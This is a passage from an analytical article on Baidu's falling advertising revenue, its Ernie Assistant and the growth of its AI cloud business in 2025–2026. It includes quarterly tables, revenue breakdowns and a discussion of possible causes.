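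In February an analyst asked how Baidu planned to make money from consumer products such as Ernie Assistant. Luo replied that the company was taking a "measured approach" and putting product quality first. "Monetization will follow naturally as the products mature," he added. He did not set a date or a target.

### Advertising revenue since 2025

Baidu reports its advertising income as online marketing revenue. It separately divides its business into AI products and a "Legacy Business", mainly traditional adverts in search results and the news feed. The table combines figures from Baidu's quarterly releases, 中国商报, and 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a critical commentary on the latest results.

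| Quarter | Online marketing (billion yuan) | AI-native marketing | Legacy Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 15.3 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| July–September 2026 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 9.4 |

In every quarter, the last two columns add up to the online marketing figure to within 0.1 billion yuan. AI-native marketing is therefore almost certainly part of online marketing, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

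The steep drop at the start of 2026 may be partly seasonal, because many businesses close for the Lunar New Year, but the year-over-year declines are just as bad. Online marketing revenue fell 22% in the first quarter of 2026, 19% in the second and 22% in the third.

AI-native marketing had looked like a replacement for the old adverts. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was up 262% on the year before, and Baidu called it a second growth curve, according to 中国商报. Growth then slowed to 110%, 36% and zero in the next three quarters, and in the third quarter of 2026 revenue fell by 15%. Some of the early growth may have come from existing advertisers switching from ordinary links to agents, which would have added little to Baidu's total advertising revenue.

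### Where would the assistant's income appear?

It isn't clear which of Baidu's revenue lines would include money earned by Ernie Assistant. Baidu's results for the last quarter of 2025 list the assistant's 202 million users under AI-native marketing services, next to the user count for the Baidu App. On the earnings call, Li discussed the assistant as one of Baidu's AI applications, which are reported as a separate revenue line.

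AI-native revenue could understate or overstate what the assistant earns. If someone reads the assistant's answer and then clicks an ordinary sponsored link, Baidu presumably counts the money under its Legacy Business. Baidu may also earn AI-native marketing revenue through a car dealer's agent from someone who has never opened the assistant.

The assistant had 83% more daily users in June 2026 than a year earlier, but second-quarter revenue from AI-native marketing was 2.6 billion yuan, the same as a year before. If the assistant's share of that revenue grew with its audience, other AI-native marketing products must have earned less.

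The cost of running the assistant is also unknown. Baidu's finance chief, Haijian He, said in February that the company had invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI since March 2023, but that figure covers all its AI work. Without separate figures for the assistant's costs and income, nobody outside Baidu can tell whether it makes a profit.

### Why did advertising fall?

Baidu gave three reasons for the decline in AI-native marketing in the third quarter of 2026: a difficult economy, changing competition, and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. 凤凰网 reported that Baidu gave these reasons only for AI-native marketing, though they could apply equally well to the larger fall in traditional adverts. Li's only comment in August on online marketing as a whole was that it "remains under pressure" (Baidu's release for the second quarter).

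On this account, part of the loss is an investment. Baidu could be showing fewer adverts now so that people get used to AI search, and it could add more once they have. Google and other internet companies also built large audiences before finding the best way to sell advertising, so the plan seems reasonable.

快马财媒 takes a much less favourable view, arguing that Baidu's answers have replaced the paid links below them, while younger users are going straight to Doubao, Yuanbao or the social app Xiaohongshu for advice. Its commentary gives no measurements of lost clicks. It also wrongly says that advertising fell below half of Baidu's revenue, excluding iQIYI, for the first time in the third quarter. According to Baidu, the share was already 48% in the first quarter.

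The two accounts overlap. "Changing competition" may be a polite way of saying that advertisers and users are going elsewhere. Baidu may also favour good answers over adverts partly because it has to, since a search page full of adverts would drive people to chatbots even faster.

The timing suggests that AI-written answers alone don't explain the fall. AI content was already on most of Baidu's mobile result pages in the third quarter of 2025, though the October figure of about 70% includes content that a model had only "prioritized", according to Yicai Global. Advertising revenue still fell by 22% over the following year. Baidu either made the answers fuller, showed fewer adverts around them, or lost income for some other reason.

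One possible cause of the fall in Baidu's advertising revenue is the Baidu App's shrinking audience. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu earned about 21.6 yuan from advertising per monthly user of the app (15.3 billion ÷ 708 million). A year later it earned about 19.7 yuan (11.9 billion ÷ 604 million). At the old rate, 604 million users would have brought in 13.1 billion yuan. By this calculation, the smaller audience accounts for about 2.2 billion of the 3.4 billion yuan decline, and lower revenue per user accounts for the other 1.2 billion.

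This probably exaggerates the effect of people leaving altogether, since light users are likely to have clicked on few adverts, and Baidu also sells advertising outside the app. The lower income per user may come partly from people who still open Baidu but now ask Doubao most of their questions. Even so, Baidu's app lost 15% of its users in a year, so the company's patience about adverts can't explain the whole decline.

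Better evidence would come from the details of Baidu's advertising auctions. The table shows what each cause would do if it acted alone.

| Measure | Baidu chooses to show fewer adverts | Advertisers leave | Users leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of searches | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Adverts shown per search | Falls | May fall, for lack of buyers | Steady |
| Number of advertisers | Steady at first | Falls | Steady at first |
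| Price per click | Steady or higher | Falls | Steady at first |

Price is the most useful of these measures for telling whether Baidu cut its advertising deliberately or lost advertisers. Prices rise if Baidu removes advertising spaces and the same businesses bid for the fewer that remain, and fall if businesses are leaving. Baidu's results for the first half of 2026 include none of these measures.

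Baidu could also run an experiment, showing one randomly chosen group of users as many adverts as before and another group fewer, then comparing how much each group earned for the company and how many people were still searching six months later. If the second group stayed longer and eventually brought in more money, putting experience first would be paying off. Outsiders could test the effect of the economy by comparing Baidu with other Chinese companies that sell advertising. If their revenue rose while Baidu's fell, a weak economy would not be the main cause of Baidu's decline.

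### The growth came from renting out computers

Baidu's total revenue hardly changed, because its cloud business grew as advertising shrank. The largest part of the cloud business is AI cloud infrastructure, which lets companies rent Baidu's computers, including the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models, instead of buying their own. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% in a year, to 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026.

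| Part of Baidu's AI business | Third quarter of 2025 (billion yuan) | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +4.0 |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 9.6 | 13.2 | +3.6 |

Baidu uses this total to say that AI brings in more than half of its revenue outside iQIYI. Cloud infrastructure supplied more than the whole of the year's increase, so the statement is not evidence that the company's chatbot has become a large business. Li has repeatedly argued that AI applications will earn more than computing power in the long run, but they had not done so by September 2026.

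Demand for the computers looks strong. Revenue from renting AI chips nearly tripled in a year, and Baidu told investors in November that its three largest customers for this service had all renewed for several years, one of them with a contract six times as long as its old one. These details come from a sponsored article on Caixin's website, which presents Baidu's business favorably. Cloud revenue has been uneven, falling from 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter to 7.3 billion in the second before recovering.

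Baidu's work on search may help its cloud business indirectly. The company has begun offering outside customers a fast Ernie model first built for Baidu Search, and it sells other companies access to its AI search through an API. Li said in February that use of the API had more than doubled between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Baidu could therefore earn money from improvements it makes for its own users even if the assistant never makes any, though it has not said how much it earns from either product.

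Cloud revenue is also less profitable than the advertising revenue it is replacing. An extra click on its search engine costs Baidu little, but renting out more computing power requires more chips, buildings and electricity. Excluding iQIYI, the share of revenue Baidu kept after direct costs fell from 47.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39.4% a year later. Revenue rose by 1% over that year, but gross profit fell by about 1.8 billion yuan.
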